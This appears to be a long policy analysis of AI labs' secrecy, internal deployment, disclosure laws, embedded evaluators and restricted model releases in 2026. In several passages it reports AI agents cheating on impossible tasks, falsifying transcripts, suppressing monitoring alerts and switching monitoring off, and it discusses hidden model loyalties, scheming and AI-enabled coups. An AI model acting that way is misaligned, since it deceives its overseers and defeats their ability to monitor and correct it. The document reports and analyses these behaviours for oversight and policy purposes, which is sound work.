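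The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the agents in the incident. Cotra told Patel that they had no protection against the model deliberately doing a poor job or lying to them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

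Cotra suspects that it mattered more that the tasks were impossible than that they involved hacking. This fits a case OpenAI has described, in which an agent given an impossible biology task also broke out and cheated. But the investigators couldn't test her explanation by changing one condition at a time, because OpenAI had shut down the main model.

Cotra values open models because anyone can repeat an experiment on them, so researchers can use them to study which kinds of training lead to cheating. But she worries most about the newest systems inside the companies, and open models give only indirect evidence of what those might do.

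## What outsiders can check, and how society prepares

Kokotajlo wants 10,000 outside researchers to study the labs' internal models, partly because they would find faults. He also worries that a secret project would leave a handful of people to decide what an extremely capable AI should do and whom it should serve. That could go badly even if the system worked exactly as its makers intended.

### Kokotajlo's argument

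In an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo argues that the leaders of a lab building AGI would have reasons to keep it secret, which would leave few people to judge whether it was safe. He thinks those people would probably get it wrong, and that if they got it right, they would hold more power than anyone has ever had. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, which is a stricter standard than OpenAI's.

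The leaders' likely reasons would be fear of a public backlash, of competitors speeding up and of the government shutting them down. The best objection is that companies have publicized their progress since he wrote. OpenAI announced its automated research intern, and Anthropic published the share of its research that Claude leads, presumably because such news impresses investors. A commenter on the AI Futures Project essay also doubted that labs would have much to hide, since everyone in the field knows which abilities they are working on next, such as longer tasks and better memory.

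But the companies choose what to announce. Anthropic said publicly that it was speeding up, then removed most of METR's best evidence of how it was doing so. So Kokotajlo's prediction seems too strong for now, though a lab much closer to AGI would have more to fear from publicity than today's labs.

He also predicts that a few dozen people would be responsible for making the newest AI safe and for judging whether they had succeeded. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and make the final decisions. Some of these decisions would hardly be technical, such as whether the AI should always obey its official instructions or should refuse and alert the public if the company's leaders become corrupt. The group would also have to decide whose side the AI should take if the company and the government disagree, and whether building a weaker system whose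 thoughts people can read would be worth the delay.

A lab that restricts its best model to a few dozen people loses a lot, because everyone else then works more slowly. OpenAI's median researcher was using hundreds of dollars' worth of AI a day by August 2026, so its strongest models can't have been much of a secret inside its research organization. But many people can use a model without knowing how dangerous it is, as the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack showed.

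Kokotajlo compares the safety decision to one in the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They did some calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. The example counts against his argument, because a small secret group answered the most important question correctly.

He answers that an AGI project will have similar arguments, with fewer calculations and more speculation, and that the people in charge will want to believe they haven't been taking huge risks. This is convincing, since nobody can yet calculate what goals a neural network will acquire. He also assigns percentages to the ways the project could go wrong, but they add up to 95 per cent and don't match his own list of categories, so they aren't reliable.

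Outside scrutiny could also make the decisions worse. One broadly sympathetic commenter estimated a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would harm safety spending. A company might neglect the risk of losing control of its AI while it dealt with lawsuits, bad press and complaints about jobs.

The last step assumes that the AI does what its makers want. They could then order it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also imagines a less dramatic route, in which the leaders fear standing trial for their reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid it. He used to think the solution was for good people to get to AGI first, but now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power.

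In the longest comment on the essay, a reader objects that publicity only transfers this power to someone else, because somebody has to choose the AI's goals. If the developers tell the president, he can take over the project. If they try to hold a worldwide vote, the government can seize control of it, or the vote can produce a terrible result, because nobody knows a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity.

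That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that openness will give everyone a share in AGI. Kokotajlo's argument requires only that outsiders can see an abuse of power while it is still incomplete, so that courts, legislators, employees and rival companies have a chance to stop it. A year's notice could be enough for that, but a few days' notice would be nearly useless.

His first remedy is for chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and that they won't do it even if they could. A company would have to publish its best internal results once its models reach certain scores. It would also publish and keep updating a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for why its systems aren't endangering the public. Employees could criticize the safety case online without asking the company first.

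### What happens inside a lab

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has studied how companies use AI systems internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems can differ from released products in their safeguards, who can use them and what they are allowed to do.

Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. A company wouldn't sell such a model to the public. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and chips, and to the training of its successor, because it needs them to do AI research. Companies test products carefully because customers complain about failures and journalists report them, but they have less reason to test a tool that only their staff use.

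When Stix and colleagues wrote this, they admitted that they had almost no public evidence about internal systems. The evidence since then mostly supports them. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack without protections that its products had. In October, OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

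The report describes two main dangers. In one, AI speeds up research so much that people can't keep up with it. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and AI researchers raise this to nine times. After t years efficiency has grown by a factor of 9^t, and since

9^0.5 = 3

the company makes a normal year's progress in six months. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, so a normal year's progress would take four months.

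The guess of a doubling matches METR's later estimate for Anthropic, although METR measured test results instead of efficiency. In a run like this, nobody has much time to study a model before the next one replaces it. If a model secretly pursues its own goals, it can sabotage safety research or pass those goals on to the next model.

The other danger is that people in the company become extremely powerful without anyone noticing. Software improvements don't require a new data centre, so Stix and colleagues think an intelligence explosion might produce no visible warning. They imagine a company whose AI workers outcompete human firms in almost any industry it enters. Regulators would work too slowly to restrain it, and unions would have little leverage over a company with hardly any human staff.

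This scenario assumes a very large lead. A company that took over one industry after another would also be easy to notice, so it could conceal its AI's abilities only until it started using them to make money.

### Coups that need fewer people

A traditional coup needs willing soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work. They are most concerned about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties hidden from their other users, and a small group having exclusive access to the best capabilities.

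Stix and colleagues draw on this work for an example in which a chief executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the company's next model. They might use it to hack into automated military systems, design new weapons in secret, or confuse the people who would normally organize resistance. The misuse could begin innocently, with a team using the model for slightly more than they should.

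Secrecy worsens the risk from exclusive access almost by definition, because a government can't prepare for cyberweapons it doesn't know exist. Releasing a product reduces that risk but can increase the risk from secret loyalties. A model with a hidden loyalty to its maker is most dangerous when armies, ministries and banks all use it, so a company with many customers has more ways to exploit such a model than SSI does. To detect a hidden loyalty, outsiders would have to inspect how the company trained the model, as well as try the finished product.

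Stix and colleagues recommend that labs test a model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, before their own staff start using it. They want written rules about which employees and AI systems may use the model and for what purposes, an oversight board that can say no, and emergency plans agreed with the government. They also suggest limiting how much critical code a model can write by itself and developing "coup evaluations" that measure whether it would help with a takeover.

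Other industries already have rules for products that nobody can buy yet. In the United States, a company that wants to test-market a new chemical must show the Environmental Protection Agency that doing so won't pose an unreasonable risk. It must then stay within the quantity and the number of exposed people it declared. Laboratories must register to possess certain dangerous germs and toxins, whether or not they plan to sell anything.

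The two proposals differ on whom to tell. Stix and colleagues would share test results and safety plans with selected staff and government agencies, and suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return. Kokotajlo fears this arrangement because a president who knows the secret can protect the company from everyone else. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to a lab's capabilities. That seems the best answer to both worries, since a coup by the company and the president would then require more people to stay quiet.

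### Has gradual release prepared anyone?

Altman argues that people and institutions adapt better if AI arrives in steps. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a gradual arrival would let people experience the benefits and harms for themselves, let the economy adjust and give governments time to regulate. In a more recent post, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compared AI with cars, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving.

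The comparison with cars is less comforting than intended, because the United States first required seat belts in new cars in 1968, 60 years after Ford began selling the Model T. But ChatGPT changed people's views much faster. In December 2022, a few weeks after its launch, 38 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent. Other things happened in those months, including the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause, but most would have attracted far less attention without ChatGPT.

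Some institutions also adapted quickly. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and reversed the policy in May, when the chancellor said the schools would teach students about AI instead. Pew found that 34 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT by mid-2025, about twice the share two years earlier.

Governments took longer. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Member states were already drafting some when ChatGPT came out, but the European Parliament greatly expanded them in 2023, and they became law in 2024. Stix and colleagues list eight government bodies for AI safety, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, nearly all created after ChatGPT. California's first law on the most capable models took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's launch, which would be too slow if the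 most important part of AI development takes only a year.

All of this is decent evidence for Altman's view. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT to itself, legislators would have had much less reason to act. It's weaker evidence for continuing to release stronger models, because most of the effect may have come from the initial shock. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, even though models had improved enormously by then.

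People may have grown used to AI without learning how capable it was becoming. Each harmless release can make the next look harmless too, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes won't notice that it can now do research.

The public also sees each system late. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and first showed it to the public in 2024. If research speeds up, the same delay will mean a larger difference in ability between the systems labs have and the ones the public has seen. People may then believe they have adapted to AI when they have adapted only to last year's model.

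In 2026 people became alarmed again, this time because of warnings and an attack rather than a product. The Los Angeles Times describes a "public reckoning" after industry insiders warned that AI was developing too rapidly. The summer's biggest scare was the attack on Hugging Face, which people learned about because Hugging Face and OpenAI told them. It's unclear whether they would have believed it without three years of using ChatGPT. Sutskever is probably right that seeing an AI do something is more persuasive than reading about it.

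### Telling people without selling anything

A lab can inform the public without having a product. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed each company as a whole, including how it monitored its AI and how fast its research was moving. METR plans to repeat these assessments periodically instead of waiting for a launch. SSI could take part now if it showed METR its best model, and it wouldn't have to sell anything or publish its method.

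Most outside testing has worked differently. OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. This protects customers, but if outside tests happen only before a release, outsiders never test a lab that releases nothing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. It argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model, and that models increasingly notice when they are being tested.

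A company can also do the opposite, selling a popular chatbot while secretly using a far better model internally. Customers who know the chatbot well would still know nothing about the system most likely to become AGI. For outsiders trying to prepare, such a lab could be worse than SSI, because SSI's silence at least makes it obvious that they don't know what it has.

One disadvantage of disclosure compared with release is that people have to take somebody's word for it. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot is as clever as its maker claims, but not whether a chart of internal test scores is accurate. Disclosure without release therefore needs either a law that punishes false statements or trustworthy people with access to the company.

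### Laws that reach unreleased models

California has the clearest law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

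The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. These summaries aren't public. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

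SSI probably escapes the most important parts of the law. It has no product and no revenue, so however powerful its model, it wouldn't have to publish a framework or send the state its summaries. If it trained a large enough model, it would still have to report critical incidents, and it couldn't punish its safety staff for warning the authorities. Legislators chose a revenue threshold to spare small start-ups, but SSI has $8 billion and is small only in revenue.

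The incident rule is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and lawyers could argue at length about whether the agents' falsified transcripts qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the California law, with the same revenue threshold, but companies will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

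In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten.

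None of this clearly applies to a model that a lab never sells. Stix and colleagues note that the Act also covers systems a company puts into service "for own use in the Union", which they think could include internal deployment. But if the lab and its computers are in California, that use may not count as "in the Union". The Act's preamble also suggests excluding models used purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or affect people's rights. A European regulator would therefore find it hard to justify inspecting SSI.

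Older laws may apply more broadly. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it had developed and tested its models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. It also reports that he calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. Boone reports that he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If Bonta wins, labs won't be able to assume that the law applies to a model only after it is sold.

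The lawsuit could also discourage disclosure. Bonta relies partly on what OpenAI itself reported, including agents switching off their monitoring. A lab that had published nothing would have given him less evidence. Laws that require every large developer to report would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

### The evaluators arrive

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. On 29 September, leaders of six companies, not including SSI, signed a White House accord that also calls for independent auditors or evaluators. All these promises are voluntary.

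Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned the next day that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it.

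Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more independent choice of evaluator on 15 October. Anthropic had begun giving a six-person team from METR employee-like access, and METR would publish its risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

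Six people can't check everything, but they can still find something important. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in November, a month after the announcement. Outsiders couldn't have measured that speed-up from Anthropic's products alone.

OpenAI had a worse start. In October it fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni, who had co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors* while at Apollo, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, but Kokotajlo's idea of employees freely criticizing a safety case looks a long way off.

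OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November, the day Bonta sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and some of the assessors have published their own terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
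| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Samples and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is much more than outsiders had before. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack each spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 days of work in total, while Apollo's team will have about 24 months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

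This access is also less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that they don't have employee-level access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

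HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), relaying an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of another safety group. She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

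Evaluators who can speak only to approved people and look only at agreed records will mostly find problems that OpenAI already suspects. In May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator free to talk to anyone might have heard about it from an engineer.

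## Delayed and restricted releases

Evaluators can examine a model before the public does because labs rarely release one as soon as it works. OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of what they build, but they have also held models back, sometimes for most of a year, and they keep certain abilities from nearly everyone. Four courses lie between SSI's plan and an immediate release:

- Delay. The lab has a working model and waits before releasing it, usually to test it or add safeguards.
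- Access for selected users. Only people or organizations the lab has approved can use the model.
- Release with some abilities blocked. Ordinary customers can use the model, but it refuses certain kinds of work.
- Cancellation after internal tests. The lab decides that the model isn't good enough or safe enough and drops it.

A lab can combine these, and the recent cases mostly do.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

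In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of convincing text, but published only a small version with 124 million weights instead of the full model's 1.5 billion. OpenAI's reason, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, was that people might use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

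The delay was already becoming less effective as a safeguard in August, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI later described its decision as "outsized caution", but it said this in hindsight, and in 2019 nobody knew what people would do with a free text generator.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before the public had a good chatbot. It chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained the following March. It also worried that a launch would set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race started anyway. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, about ten months after it had a working model, because Claude was no longer so far ahead of what people could already use.

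Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the rush by at most about half a year. Anthropic gave up its chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, but its later revenue shows that this didn't ruin the company.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on the same day as Claude, after a delay it used partly to make the model safer. Brockman told Stratechery the delay lasted six months, but he also recalled that training finished "in August or so", which would make it nearly seven.

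### One model under two names

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, after spending 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's own systems. It had never taken this precaution before. In tests, the model could work without human help to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers.

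On 7 April Anthropic announced that it wouldn't offer the model to the general public. Instead it gave access to organizations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. In the model's system card, a long report on its abilities and safety, Anthropic explained that skills that help defenders find flaws would also help attackers. It added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous models, hadn't required the restriction. Anthropic had not previously published a system card for a model that most readers couldn't use.

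Access has widened since then, with one interruption. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries to its partner programme, Project Glasswing. Customers later lost access to the next version, Mythos 5, because of US export controls. Anthropic restored it for some American organizations once the government approved. By November 2026, security teams and biologists could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

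Everyone else can use Claude Fable, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. If that test is typical, a customer who doesn't work on cybersecurity or dangerous biology loses almost nothing by using the restricted version.

### Astra without its best tricks

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target given only a goal. In one test on recent flaws in a web browser's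 code, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it improved its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives Astra's hacking skills and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for more urgent safety work.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got the model first and other paying customers would follow, but users on the free and cheapest plans would not get access. The standard version refuses advanced cyber work, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers could use Astra for such work, and OpenAI planned to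 admit more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

It is hard to block an ability completely. When OpenAI tested tricks for getting forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors suspicious accounts more closely.

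OpenAI expects the filters to interrupt some legitimate tasks as well, including some with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks increase. Brockman similarly complained to Stratechery that the instinct to restrict access "massively" after Mythos appeared had delayed defenders. He was criticizing a competitor's policy, and OpenAI then adopted a milder version of it.

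### The model OpenAI dropped

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Earlier that month, Altman had told Axios that OpenAI would probably now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". The dropped release appears to be an example of this.

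Holding back GPT-6.1 didn't delay OpenAI much. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after customers would have received 6.1. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the original GPT-6 Astra on a test of AI agents at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 as Critical for cyber risk. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that the company added more filters while working to let more verified specialists bypass them.

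If GPT-6.2 was already on the way, OpenAI lost fairly little by cancelling its predecessor. Cancelling a model that had taken a year to build and had no replacement would be much harder, especially with a rival about to launch.

### How long the public waits

In his 2025 AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo guessed that it would take three to nine months for the public to hear about a new ability. The gap between internal and public access is longer if the lab announces a model before the public can use it. These cases allow a rough estimate of both delays.

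| Model | Existed inside the lab | Months until announced | Months until public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | By February 2019 | Unknown | Almost 9, or more |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | About 10 | About 10 |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 7 | 7, or 6 through Microsoft's Bing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 1.4 | About 3.5, as Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late July 2026 | About 0.5 | About 1.3 |

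Two of the dates are uncertain. The start date for Astra is Willison's guess about when OpenAI's staff got access. The figure for Mythos assumes that Anthropic released Fable 5, which offered similar abilities with safeguards, when it published the system card in early June.

Kokotajlo's range fits GPT-4 well and is slightly too short for the first Claude. But the labs announced both 2026 models within about six weeks, much sooner than he guessed. For ordinary abilities, one to four months now looks like a better estimate of the gap between internal and public models at OpenAI and Anthropic. The models' most dangerous abilities stay private much longer. Almost nine months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, ordinary customers still couldn't use a Claude model with those hacking skills unblocked.

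The table covers a small sample of models that two companies chose to talk about. The true gaps are somewhat longer than those in the table, because a model can have an ability before it finishes training or before most staff can try it. The table also leaves out any much better model that a lab has never mentioned.

Others share Kokotajlo's expectation that labs will become more secretive as AGI approaches. Of the 20 people who gave clear answers in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half thought labs would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and 20 per cent expected a public release. One participant predicted that a lab would distill its big model into cheaper models and sell those, but never sell the big model itself, partly because rivals might distill it.

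So far OpenAI has been more open than the interviewees described. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. But the interviewees may have had a much stronger system in mind, and a lab could sell a model that is good at AI research while keeping a better one for itself.

### A month is worth more than it was

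A delay of a few months hides more when AI is improving faster. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it works out at 2 points a month. The amount of progress the public can't see is then

hidden points = points per month × months of delay

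At this rate, a three-month gap hides 6 points of progress and a nine-month gap hides 18, slightly more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If research went twice as fast, a lab would build up the same 18-point lead in four and a half months.

The rate of 2 points a month may be too high. Epoch's trend for the best models since September 2024 is about 14 points a year. At that rate, a nine-month gap would hide 10.5 points of progress, or 21 if progress were twice as fast.

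### A head start for defenders

Restrictions on hacking skills are temporary, because other labs eventually build models with the same skills and let anyone download them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months. In October 2026, Epoch also reported that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

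Brockman calls the period in which defenders have better tools than attackers the "Defender's Window". He told Stratechery that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and used Astra to look for weaknesses in them. But if the window lasts six months, a hospital that waits three months for permission to use a restricted model loses about half of it. Slow vetting may keep the model from attackers and still leave most defenders unprepared when the open version arrives.

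### What each choice gains and loses

The table compares restricted access with the two extremes. Entries marked E are based on documented cases or measurements, and those marked A mainly on argument.

| Effect | Full secrecy | Restricted access | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | None, so investors have to pay (E) | Nearly full if the lab blocks a few abilities, much less if it admits few users (A) | Enough to pay for research at a very successful lab (E) |
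| Feedback | Staff, paid judges and simulated users (E) | Fewer users, but more of them experts (A) | Plenty, though some of it misleads (E) |
| Imitation | Rivals depend on leaks and guesses (A) | Hard if the lab admits few users, easy if it only blocks abilities (A) | Rivals can train on the model's answers (E) |
| Misuse | Possible only for insiders and thieves (A) | Safeguards stop most forbidden requests in a lab's own tests (E) | Criminals and state-backed hackers can sign up (E) |
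| Outside scrutiny | Only from people the lab invites (E) | From approved users, chosen testers and readers of whatever the lab publishes (E) | Anyone can test the product, but not the lab's internal models (E) |

The entries for full secrecy and full release are based on years of experience, but labs have restricted their best models on this scale only since the spring of 2026. Nobody has measured how much revenue Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos, or how many attacks the restriction prevented.

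The two kinds of restriction also solve different problems. Fable's safeguards make it less useful to a hacker, but a rival can still collect its answers to coding questions and train on them. Mythos Preview was much harder to copy because so few organizations could use it, but that also left it with far fewer potential customers. A lab should block the dangerous abilities and sell the rest if it mainly fears criminals, but it has to keep most people out if it mainly fears that competitors will catch up.

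### Who decides who gets in

The main objection to restricted access is that a private company chooses who benefits from a powerful technology and who may inspect it. Anthropic picked Mythos Preview's first users, so the maintainers of a small software project left off the list had to defend it with weaker tools. The export controls on Mythos 5 show that a government can also change who has access overnight.

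It may be worse that the lab chooses who inspects its model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that public pressure can't correct problems in a model used only inside a company, even though the lab uses such models to build its next products. Restricted access allows some outside pressure, but the outsiders who know most about the model are customers and partners who want to keep using it, so they have a good reason to complain privately.

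Someone has to decide who gets access to a model that can break into well-defended systems, because if anyone can use it, attackers will too. But a lab that restricts a model can still share information about it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that labs publish summaries of what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details in confidence. Labs would report test scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

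Charnock and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to the proposal. If a lab reveals that it has moved a lot of computing power to internal work, rivals may feel pressure to move theirs too.

Invited inspectors can be useful. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. British and American government testers also found ways around unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies then strengthened them.

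External testers need enough time with a model as well as permission to test it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that longer tests give more assurance but may delay a release. The model may also change so much in the last 20 business days before release that testers examine a different version from the one customers get. A six-week delay therefore helps testers only if the lab gives them access near the start and tests the final version again.

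These arguments are good reasons to restrict dangerous abilities, but they don't justify letting the company choose its inspectors. Application programmes such as Anthropic's are fairer than invitations because outsiders can at least ask to join, though Anthropic still decides who is accepted. Kokotajlo's proposal to let in thousands of outside researchers goes further, because a company that could easily find a few evaluators who won't embarrass it would struggle to find thousands.
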